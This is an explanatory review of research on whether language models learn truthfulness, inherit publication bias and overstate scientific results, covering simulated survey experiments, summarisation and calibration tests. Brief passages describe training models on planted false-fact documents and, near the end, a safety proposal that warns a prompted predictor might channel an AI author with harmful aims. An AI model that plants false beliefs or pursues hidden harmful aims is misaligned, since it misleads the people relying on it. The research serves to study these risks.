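Krestnikov's problems carried no sign of who had solved them. Most real text carries some sign of its author, which a model could use to recognise reliable authors and judge their other claims. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models do this by grouping authors. Truthful sources may share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could learn to represent them as one "truthful persona", infer from the context whether the current author fits it, and continue the text accordingly.

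Joshi and colleagues invented authors who wrote equations with made-up operators. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one corpus, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In a second corpus, each author was truthful about some operators and untruthful about the rest. The researchers then added new authors whose training examples left out one operator. When trained on the first corpus, the model predicted true answers on the missing operator for a truthful new author and false answers for an untruthful one. When trained on the second, it showed no clear pattern and predicted false answers even for the most truthful new author.

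They also trained Alpaca, an early assistant model, on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Its truthfulness on other questions about unrelated facts rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement. The model had probably learned to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers before this extra training, but it may instead have learned during the training that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA.

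A model can also infer which sources to trust from their records. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source. When these always matched TechNews, the model gave the TechNews version for the remaining 20 chatbots 98% of the time. When they matched in three quarters of cases, it still did so 92% of the time. This test only required the model to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

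The descriptions without a source served as an answer key. Replications and trial registries could do the same for science, but only where somebody has checked a result or registered a study. Style is less useful for judging journal articles, because a careful study and one that got its result by chance follow the same conventions. If a model's truthful persona includes everyone who writes like a scientist, it will also include researchers who did not publish their null results.

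### Why next-word training might reward a sense of truth

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain why a text predictor might track truthfulness without labels. They assume that false statements tend to occur together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than others to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

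Their toy corpus consists of pairs of statements, each giving a subject and an attribute, such as a country and its capital. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that ignores this link expects the second attribute to be correct with a probability of about ρ, whatever came first. A model that checks the first attribute against memory knows whether to expect a correct answer or a random one. When there are many possible attributes, the check reduces the average prediction loss by

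*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit per pair if half the pairs are true, and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. The second figure is small, but it was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn the difference between true and false statements. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. After around 7,500, its internal states began to separate true statements from false ones, and it became less confident after a false statement.

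The network combines the attribute it has memorised for a subject with the attribute in the text. If the two match, they partly cancel, which shortens the vector (a list of numbers) representing the text so far. A later step rescales every vector to the same length, so it magnifies the remaining contents of a shorter vector more. Those contents include the memorised answer for the next subject, so the model predicts that answer more confidently after a true statement.

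Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The probability it gave to the correct ending of a sentence was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues had already shown in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that the correct answer can still be recovered in such cases. They looked for a pattern in a model's internal states that gave a statement and its negation opposite truth values. When they put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80% to 71%, while the accuracy of answers read from its internal states stayed above 82%. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models they tested.

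The evidence that false claims cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels describe whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place contains a "false" event.

"Truth" in the toy model also means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. By that standard, a mistaken finding counts as true if most papers on the subject repeat it. When the researchers trained the whole network only on true pairs, it did not learn to separate true statements from false ones, because the distinction could not improve its predictions. A model trained on a literature without visible failures might similarly gain little from learning to tell flukes from sound results.

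### Recognising bad text and discounting it

Later experiments show that a model can recognise unreliable text and still absorb its claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on invented documents that contained false facts and clear signs that those facts were false. When asked directly, the models easily identified the documents as untrustworthy. Training still moved their beliefs towards the false facts, though less than it did without the warnings. An instruction to pretend that the information was true prevented this shift. If the result carries over to ordinary training, a model could explain publication bias and still accept a positive abstract without question.

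A model's grasp of truth can also come and go during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive saved versions of the open model OLMo3. They showed each version correctly labeled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models repeatedly switched between judging by what is true and by what sounds true, while their scores on common benchmarks stayed steady. In another test, the examples contained a misleading pattern that competed with simple subtraction. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 81% to 0% and then recovered within about 40 billion of the trillions of word fragments used in training. Larger models generally did better on these tests, but they switched in the same way on harder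 tasks.

The effect of false text also depends on what a model has to do with it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. Asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that relied on the same facts, they made choices based on the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Misleading wording led models to assert that people had been arrested for arson even when the posts kept the uninflated count of 24. This is closer to the problem of lopsided science, where a paper's framing can mislead even when its numbers are right.

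Some current models rely less on a source when the prompt says it is unreliable, but others do not. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to sources with different stated accuracies. When the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, the rate of deferring to the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model and from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model. GPT-5.4 changed little, and Qwen3-32B followed poor and good sources at similar rates. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions. Both moved towards a hint even when the prompt said that its source was right 0% of the time, which should have made the suggested answer less likely. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a reliable source and ignore an unreliable one, and none ignored it completely.

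### How larger models learned that bananas are yellow

Models have partly overcome one distortion caused by omission. People rarely state the obvious, so they mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books. They asked people about the colours of 521 objects and compared the answers with language models' predictions. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that books mention most often gave the right answer 44% of the time. The best versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all fairly small models, scored between 34% and 43%.

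Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on larger models. With five examples in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 identified the typical colour of these objects 82% of the time. Google's PaLM reached 53% with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 62 billion and 81% with 540 billion. Across all the objects, the larger versions of PaLM agreed more with people and slightly less with the word counts. Without the examples in the prompt, the largest PaLM scored only 53%.

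Liu and colleagues suggest two ways the models may have recovered the missing fact. The counts cover only colours that appear directly before an object's name, so the typical colour may appear in longer passages that larger models remember better. The models may also have learned that "most bananas" introduces what is usual, while a passing mention of a green banana does not. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. In the book counts from Paik and colleagues, about 6% of mentions of single-colour objects include a colour, compared with 20% for things like shirts and cars, which come in any colour. A lack of colour words may therefore be another clue that an object has a typical colour, though it doesn't show which colour.

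Larger models have not recovered every kind of omitted information. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from images and their captions. People who write captions seldom count objects, describe their positions, say what is absent or mention what happened before and after. Only about 0.1% of captions in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, describe a spatial relation in a way that a model could learn from. Across 32 versions of the open model OpenCLIP, larger models and more data did not improve performance on spatial or temporal questions and barely improved it on negation. Counting improved, but too slowly to approach human performance. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help.

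Colour is easier because black looks similar on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can apply what it learned from one object to another, whereas scenes from before a game and before an exam look nothing alike. Some commercial models scored above 95% on the spatial questions, but their developers have not disclosed the training data, so it is unclear why. Kamath and colleagues had more success by asking caption writers for the missing information. With explicit instructions, the number of captions out of 100 that said what was absent rose from 2 to 52, and the number that described a before or after rose from 2 to 44.

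Text offers fewer clues about unpublished results than about the colour of bananas. People leave out a banana's colour because almost everyone knows it, but that common knowledge also informs other text, such as advice on when the fruit is ripe. Only a few people know about an unpublished null result, so hardly anyone can write something that depends on it. Its absence is also harder to interpret. If no paper says that a compound treats a disease, researchers may have tried it and failed, or nobody may have tried it.

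A model has a better chance of learning how often such attempts fail, because reviews and news reports discuss the failure rates of drug candidates. Even if it learns that rate, it may not be able to identify which apparently untested ideas have already failed. To find those, someone has to ask the people who did the work, as Franco and colleagues did for the TESS experiments.

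## Do current models overstate results when they predict or summarise science?

The training experiments above mostly used small models or invented facts. Researchers can also test finished models on real science by asking them to predict experimental results or summarise published papers. Many of these tests show that models exaggerate. It is harder to show that they learned this from journals, because several other faults would produce the same pattern.

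### Predicting survey experiments

In 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that tested how well GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects, such as how far a message changed people's opinions. The team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical people and the material from each version of an experiment, and asked it to predict how those people would answer. They then calculated the difference between the predicted answers to two versions and compared it with the real effect.

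The predicted and real effects correlated strongly. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used slightly different data and found a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so the model was not just recalling results. Pooled forecasts from people were about as accurate. In a second archive of 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments at once), the correlations were lower, but they were similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

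GPT-4 also systematically overestimated effect sizes. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary on the study that the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones.

The unpublished studies make this comparison more informative. Published effects are often too large because of the winner's curse, so a model that predicted them accurately would still overstate the true effects. This is less of a problem with an archive that also contains unpublished work, such as the TESS archive used for the file drawer counts.

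Other tests of older models gave mixed results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, against 0.87 for a group of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Lehr (2024) reports that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data.

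### How the ranking can be right when the sizes are wrong

Doubling all of a model's predictions does not change their correlation with the real effects. Suppose a letter raises turnout by 1 point, a phone call by 2 and a visit by 4. A model that predicts 2, 4 and 8 points has a correlation of 1 with the real effects, although every prediction is double the real effect. The model would still help a campaign choose the best method.

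A model that predicts effects at twice their true size would be a poor guide to how many people a study needs. The required sample is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on its prediction would recruit a quarter of the necessary participants. A study planned to have 80% power would then have about 29%.

Random error in the predictions is unlikely to explain a factor of two, so the predictions must be systematically exaggerated. If each prediction were the real effect plus an unrelated error, a correlation of 0.85 would mean that the predictions varied only about 18% more than the real effects.

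Publication bias could make models overstate results. If a model learned how much letters raise voter turnout from inflated published estimates, it would overestimate the effect of a new letter, even if it had never seen the study testing that letter. But simulated participants can also exaggerate effects for reasons unrelated to what journals publish.

### Simulated people who are too alike

Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations:

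*d* = (average answer with treatment − average answer without it) / standard deviation of the answers

Suppose a message raises people's support for a policy by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. The effect is then 0.2 standard deviations. If a model predicts the same 4-point change but its simulated people's answers vary half as much, the effect doubles to 0.4 standard deviations.

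*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) reported early evidence from GPT-3.5 that simulated participants vary too little. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

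Too little variation in simulated answers can also distort an effect measured in percentage points. Suppose 48% of people normally agree with a statement and 52% agree after reading a message. A model that always gives each simulated person the more probable answer would predict a change from 0% to 100%. If the real figures were 60% and 64%, the same model would predict 100% both times, and so no effect. Real models are less extreme, but the example shows that uniform answers can exaggerate some effects and hide others.

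A person paid to complete an online survey may skim the message, while a model simulating that person processes every word. The model may also recognise what the experiment is testing and produce the answers that the hypothesis predicts.

Models differ greatly in how much they exaggerate. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, either with or without a credibility label generated by AI. They gave three models the same headlines and labels, along with short descriptions of the participants, and analysed all the ratings the same way. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings (after allowing for political affiliation), compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Google's Gemma 2, and 16.8% for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. Llama's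 effect was about eight times the human one, relative to the remaining variation in the ratings.

If inherited publication bias were the main cause, models trained on broadly similar scientific literature should exaggerate by more similar amounts. But this is only one experiment, and the Llama model has just 3 billion parameters. GPT-5.2's result suggests a better model can get the size about right.

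Some tests have found that models understate effects instead. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used a public archive of tests in which the website Upworthy showed people different headlines for the same article and recorded how many clicked. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to predict a typical user's click rate for each headline. Its predictions recovered only 39% of the headlines' real effect on clicks.

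The Upworthy test did not require the model to simulate many different people, which removes one source of exaggeration. It also used a smaller model and measured clicks instead of survey answers, so it can't show which difference mattered. But it does show that language models don't overstate every kind of experimental effect.

### When null results turn significant

Other researchers have rerun published experiments with simulated participants to see whether the findings replicate. Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, retested 133 findings from 45 studies in the *Journal of Marketing*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to create 19,447 simulated participants, matched each sample to the original in size and composition, and showed the participants the original text, images and videos.

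The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects, such as a difference between two advertisements. They reproduced 68% of main effects and interactions combined, where an interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. These percentages imply that the simulations reproduced only six or seven of the 22 interactions. The papers appeared between January 2023 and May 2024, and the model was released in June 2024, so some of the papers may have been in its training data.

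A simulation's high replication rate may exceed the rate that new human participants would produce. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large project that found similar success rates across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. The true replication rate for the marketing findings is unknown, but as an illustration, if half of them would hold up with new people, a simulation that reproduced 76% must have reproduced at least 26 of every 50 that would fail. Researchers can't use a simulation that agrees with nearly every published paper to identify which papers to doubt.

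Null results give clearer reason for concern. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

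*Can AI replace human subjects?*, an earlier version of the study, gives more detail for GPT-4 on 154 experiments. The simulations produced a significant effect in 71.6% of cases where the original study had reported a null result. Yeykelis and colleagues cite a replication rate of 76% for the main effects in the same work. A significant result from GPT-4 was therefore only about 1.06 times as likely when the human study had found an effect as when it had not, so on its own it is almost no evidence that a human study would find one. The direction of the effect is more informative, because the 76% counts only effects that went the same way as the original.

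GPT-4 could be right in some of these cases, because small studies often miss real effects. But this would explain all of the 71.6% only if nearly three quarters of the null results were false negatives.

The sizes of the simulated effects suggest that publication bias is not the whole explanation. Only 19.44% of GPT-4's confidence intervals, the ranges of values compatible with its simulated data, contained the original effect size. If both studies had sampled the same population with equal numbers of participants, about 83% should have contained it. Most of GPT-4's effects were larger than the upper end of the original study's 95% confidence interval. Published effects like the originals already tend to be inflated by the winner's curse. A model that had only absorbed the effect sizes in journals would reproduce them, so something else must have enlarged them further. Simulated people who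 are too alike could explain both the inflated sizes and the false positives, because lower variation makes even small differences statistically significant.

Models also rarely produce null claims when they suggest research ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. None of the models spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, while people did so more freely. Training mostly on positive papers might explain this, but the task may also have contributed, because a request for a research idea usually invites a claim that something has an effect. In the study's analysis of 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, null claims fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. If models caused some of that fall, future models will learn from a record with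 even fewer null results.

### When frontier models expect too little

The best evidence against a general bias towards success comes from biology. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a test built from 96,000 hypotheses that real experiments had tested. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model is given up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some not, and estimates the probability that the hidden result of the real experiment supports the hypothesis.

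Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, two frontier models from 2026, on average gave hypotheses too low a probability of being supported, but they ranked the hypotheses fairly well. When a supported hypothesis was paired with an unsupported one, Claude gave the supported one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74%. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, which is called AUROC.

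The probabilities themselves were much less accurate. Igoe and colleagues measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses in the test are supported, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Neither frontier model did significantly better than that.

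For example, suppose half of a set of hypotheses are supported, and a model gives each of those a probability of 30% and each of the others 10%. Its ranking is perfect, but its Brier score is (0.7² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.25, the same as for always answering 50%. GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments were also in the right order but on the wrong scale, though the probabilities here are too low overall rather than too high.

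These models may not underestimate how often biological hypotheses succeed. Igoe and colleagues deliberately selected equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses because their source data were unbalanced. In ordinary data, most drugs probably do not strongly change the activity of most genes. Suppose that only 10% of such hypotheses are true, and that the evidence for one of them justifies a probability of 25%. Selecting cases so that half are true multiplies the odds of each hypothesis by nine, which raises the correct probability to 75%. A model with accurate knowledge of ordinary biology would therefore look much too pessimistic on the balanced test.

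Igoe and colleagues partly checked this by telling the models to start from a probability of 50%, which modestly improved calibration but made the ranking worse. A model that was well calibrated for ordinary data and adjusted correctly for the new base rate should have become well calibrated without ranking any worse. The test's artificial balance may therefore explain some of the pessimism, but the models also seem to have trouble using a base rate they are given.

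EDB-Bio is also a weak test of publication bias because of where its data come from. Two of its three parts use large datasets that record measurements for many combinations of genes and cells, whether or not the results were interesting. The third uses published links between genes and traits. Most of the hypotheses therefore resemble routine measurements more than the claims made in journal articles. A model could give realistic odds for such measurements and still expect too many headline findings to be true.

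All the models in EDB-Bio also tended to change their probabilities too much after seeing new evidence, and this result may matter more for readers of biased journals. The worst was the open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first. Its changes in log odds were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. Suppose a model starts with a 10% probability and reads a positive result that should double the odds, raising the probability to 18%. If its change in log odds is three times as large as it should be, it multiplies the odds by eight and arrives at 47%. Even a pessimistic model could therefore become too confident after reading a few papers, especially if the null results are missing.

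Training can correct much of this. Igoe and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 to minimise its Brier score on these questions, after which it was much better calibrated and its predictions shifted by close to the right amount. When they trained another version on two parts of the question set and tested it on the third, its general level of confidence carried over, but its ability to rank the hypotheses did not. They note that the calibration may have carried over because all three parts have the same 50:50 balance.

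### Knowing when a prediction is reliable

A model that made large errors could still be useful if it gave low confidence to its bad predictions. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They took the experiments from papers published after March 2025 to keep the answers out of the models' training data. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or a written explanation.

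The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts. Some models beat the experts, but the experts were much better at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked both groups to rate how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest ratings and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy.

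The models tested included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. All three have since been replaced, so newer models may do better. Background information selected by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but background information the models wrote themselves often lowered it by introducing misleading assumptions or irrelevant details.

SciPredict shows that models are poorly calibrated, but not that they overpredict success. Many of its questions are about what an experiment found, and no single answer counts as a success. A wrong number can also be too high or too low. To test for publication bias, researchers would have to check whether the wrong answers tend towards larger effects or confirmed hypotheses.

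### Summaries that go too far

Models can also overstate results when they have the source text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. A summary may drop the limits on who the result applies to, turning "most of the patients improved" into "patients improve". It may change the past tense, which describes one sample, to the present. Or it may turn a finding into a recommendation, such as advising doctors to use a treatment.

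Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalisation of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one when the prompt only asked for a summary and when it also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
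| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect, so a writer can summarise briefly without generalising more broadly.

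These errors are mismatches between a summary and its source, whether or not the claim is true. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in its participants, the sentence "the drug lowers blood pressure" goes beyond the trial even if later research proves it right. A faithful summary could also repeat a false positive. Peters and Chin-Yee checked summaries against the original text and did not judge whether the original conclusions were justified.

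The results also don't show that models would give a high probability to the broader claims. A model might write "the drug lowers blood pressure" because summaries often use short sentences in the present tense, yet give only a 60% probability that the drug would work in another group of patients. Some evidence suggests that the overstatement comes from how models write. When Peters and Chin-Yee minimised the randomness in some models' word choice, the odds of a generalisation fell by 76%. That setting is unlikely to have such a large effect on what a model had learned about medicine.

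Models may have learned to overgeneralise from scientists and journalists, who often do it in their own writing. That bias would come from the training text but have a different cause from publication bias, because authors could still describe positive results too broadly even if journals published every null result. Researchers could separate the two faults by asking a model to summarise a trial and, separately, to estimate how likely the same result would be in a new trial with different patients. If the summary is too broad but the probability is well calibrated, the model only needs to write more carefully, but if the probability is also too high, editing the summary won't solve the problem.

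### A test on clinical trials

Lee proposes a more direct test of whether models expect too much success. Researchers would choose 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, and extract what was known when each trial began, including the drug, the disease, the phase and the design. They would hide the outcome and ask several models for each trial's probability of success. Lee predicts that models will overestimate this probability for the trials that failed.

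Researchers can sample trials from the registry whether or not a journal published them, but the design needs several changes. AUROC, one of Lee's main measures, can't detect optimism because a model that adds 20 percentage points to every probability still ranks the trials in the same order. High probabilities for failed trials aren't enough to show optimism either, because a quarter of the trials that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 75% chance of success should fail. Researchers should instead compare the average predicted probability with the share of all the trials that succeeded. With 500 trials, that share would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so they could easily detect an average overestimate of 10 points.

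Researchers would also have to use trials whose results appeared after the models' training data ended, because otherwise a model might remember the outcome. The sample should include trials that stopped early, since some stop when the treatment shows little promise. If researchers use only completed trials, the success rate will be higher than for all the trials that began, and an optimistic model could appear well calibrated.

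Lee's second experiment would test whether examples of failure improve a model's predictions. The model would first be given no extra information, only successful trials, only failed ones, both kinds, or both kinds with an explanation of why the failures happened. Lee expects the successful trials alone to make predictions worse and the explained failures to help most. The experiment would show how a one-sided selection of documents in the prompt affects predictions, but not whether one-sided training data caused the original errors, since information about failures could also correct optimism that came from somewhere else.

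### Separating publication bias from its rivals

A model that overestimates the success of clinical trials might have learned from a biased literature, or its post-training may have made it too encouraging. To distinguish these explanations, Lee suggests comparing the share of positive results in journals with the success rate in trial registries for each medical field, then checking whether models make larger errors where the gap is wider. A generally encouraging model should be too optimistic even in fields where the gap is small.

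Even a clear pattern would need careful interpretation, because fields with strong publication bias may differ in other ways, such as smaller studies or less reliable measurements, that would make their results harder to predict. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing fields with similar study sizes and success rates but different rules for registering and reporting trials.

Researchers could use existing data from simulated experiments to test how much of the exaggeration comes from a lack of variation. They could divide the simulated difference between conditions by the standard deviation of real people's answers. If this brings the effects down to the right size, the simulated people were too alike. If the difference is still too large, researchers could ask the model to predict the average effect directly, without simulating anyone. Publication bias should inflate this prediction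 too, but problems specific to role-playing individual participants should disappear.

Another test uses published findings that other researchers have since repeated on many more people. Each finding has two estimates of the same effect, the original and a more reliable one from the replication. A model that had absorbed the published record without correction would predict effects close to the original estimates, while one that had corrected for publication bias would come closer to the replications. A model whose predictions exceeded both must have another source of error. *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, by Wong and Maier, uses simulated participants to rerun studies from two large replication projects in psychology, business and management, which suit this comparison well.

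The most direct test would change only how the training experiments are selected. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled much of the necessary data, with 2.9 million individual responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Training on these responses improved their models' predictions for unseen experiments. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a random sample of the experiments and another on an equal number that all had significant results. Both copies would learn how much real people vary, so if the second predicted larger effects in new experiments, the selection of significant results would be the likely cause.

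## What does a prompt for a prestigious or future breakthrough paper select for?

Someone who wants good research from a text predictor can ask it to continue a document that would exist only if the research had gone well. The prompt might be the title page of a paper in a leading journal, or the first lines of a textbook chapter on a problem that nobody has solved yet. The predictor then fills in what such a document would probably contain. The prompt can specify that people published or praised the work, but not that they were right to, so the value of the answer depends on how well journals and reviewers tell good research from bad.

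### The strategy

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* as a way to get safe and useful work from powerful models. Their main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would have a model predict what human researchers would write in circumstances where their work would be unusually good.

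Hubinger and colleagues think of a language model as a predictive model of the world that gets its information through "cameras", meaning the whole process by which people write text, post it online and collect it for training. A prompt is evidence that the cameras have recorded a certain text. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced that text, and predicts what the cameras would record next. If a user gives it a prompt that shows a researcher starting a project and asks for the results a year later, the model has to predict the work in between. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work out of such models, partly because prediction is a simple goal to train for and partly because text by human authors is likely to be fairly safe. Their main worry is that the most likely author of an extraordinarily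 good paper may be an AI with harmful aims, much as the most likely player of an extraordinarily strong chess game is now a computer.

Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version on GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model generated text saying that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, it generated text saying that the report presented a full solution. The sample they print is an introduction that promises principles and strategies without giving any. They point out that they had obtained a prediction of an article that claims to solve alignment, and could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt. They call this kind of prompt an "observation conditional" because it specifies what is observed but leaves open what is true.

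A paper from the future could draw on decades of further research, but a model trained only on past text may not treat a future date in its prompt as genuine. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of the time wrote present-day text with a false date. One version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper excerpts as inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had classified the same excerpts as authentic with an earlier date. The researchers had used a future date in one of their examples, but dropped it after further tests left them unsure that it had any effect.

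The model might also treat the prompt as fiction, since "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' post. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding more observations to the prompt, such as news reports about the textbook and cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers who accept its solution. They also suggest training models on text labelled with its date and web address, so that a prompt can specify when and where a document appeared. These details would help establish that experts really endorsed the textbook, but the experts could still be mistaken.

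### How a higher bar inflates results

Selective journals can make this problem worse by strengthening the winner's curse. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* (Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli, 2008) compares journals to auctions for oil drilling rights. The companies' estimates of how much oil a site holds may be about right on average, but the company with the highest estimate bids the most, so the winner tends to overpay. Journals that prefer the most spectacular results similarly select overestimates, which mislead their readers.

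The size of the curse follows from the normal distribution. Measure everything in standard errors, and let θ be the true effect. Each study's estimate is θ plus a chance error that averages zero. If a journal prints only estimates above a bar *c*, the average printed estimate is

θ + φ(*c* − θ) / [1 − Φ(*c* − θ)]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The fraction is the average chance error among the studies that meet the threshold.

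Suppose the true effect equals one standard error, and a journal publishes only estimates above 1.96 standard errors, the usual significance threshold. It will publish about 17% of studies, and their average estimate will be 1 + 0.252/0.169, or about 2.5 times the true effect. A stricter journal with a threshold of 3 will publish only about 2% of studies, and their average estimate will be about 3.4 times the true effect. A predictor that matches these journals will therefore write larger estimates when the prompt names the stricter one, even though the true effect is the same.

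The comparison changes if the stricter journal also requires larger studies. Four times as many participants halve the standard error, and nine times as many cut it to a third. The table shows the average published estimate as a multiple of the true effect.

| Participants | Bar at 1.96 | Bar at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Four times as many | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Nine times as many | 1.1 | 1.3 |

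A large study in the strict journal exaggerates the effect by about 30%, far less than a small study in the ordinary journal. Specifying a large sample in the prompt would therefore get more realistic numbers from a predictor than specifying a famous journal.

Exaggeration in real studies can be as large as in the top row. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat positive findings from 164 papers in 54 well-known journals. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, a ratio of 2.5. The match with the calculation is a coincidence, since some of the original effects may not exist and others may have changed with the setting.

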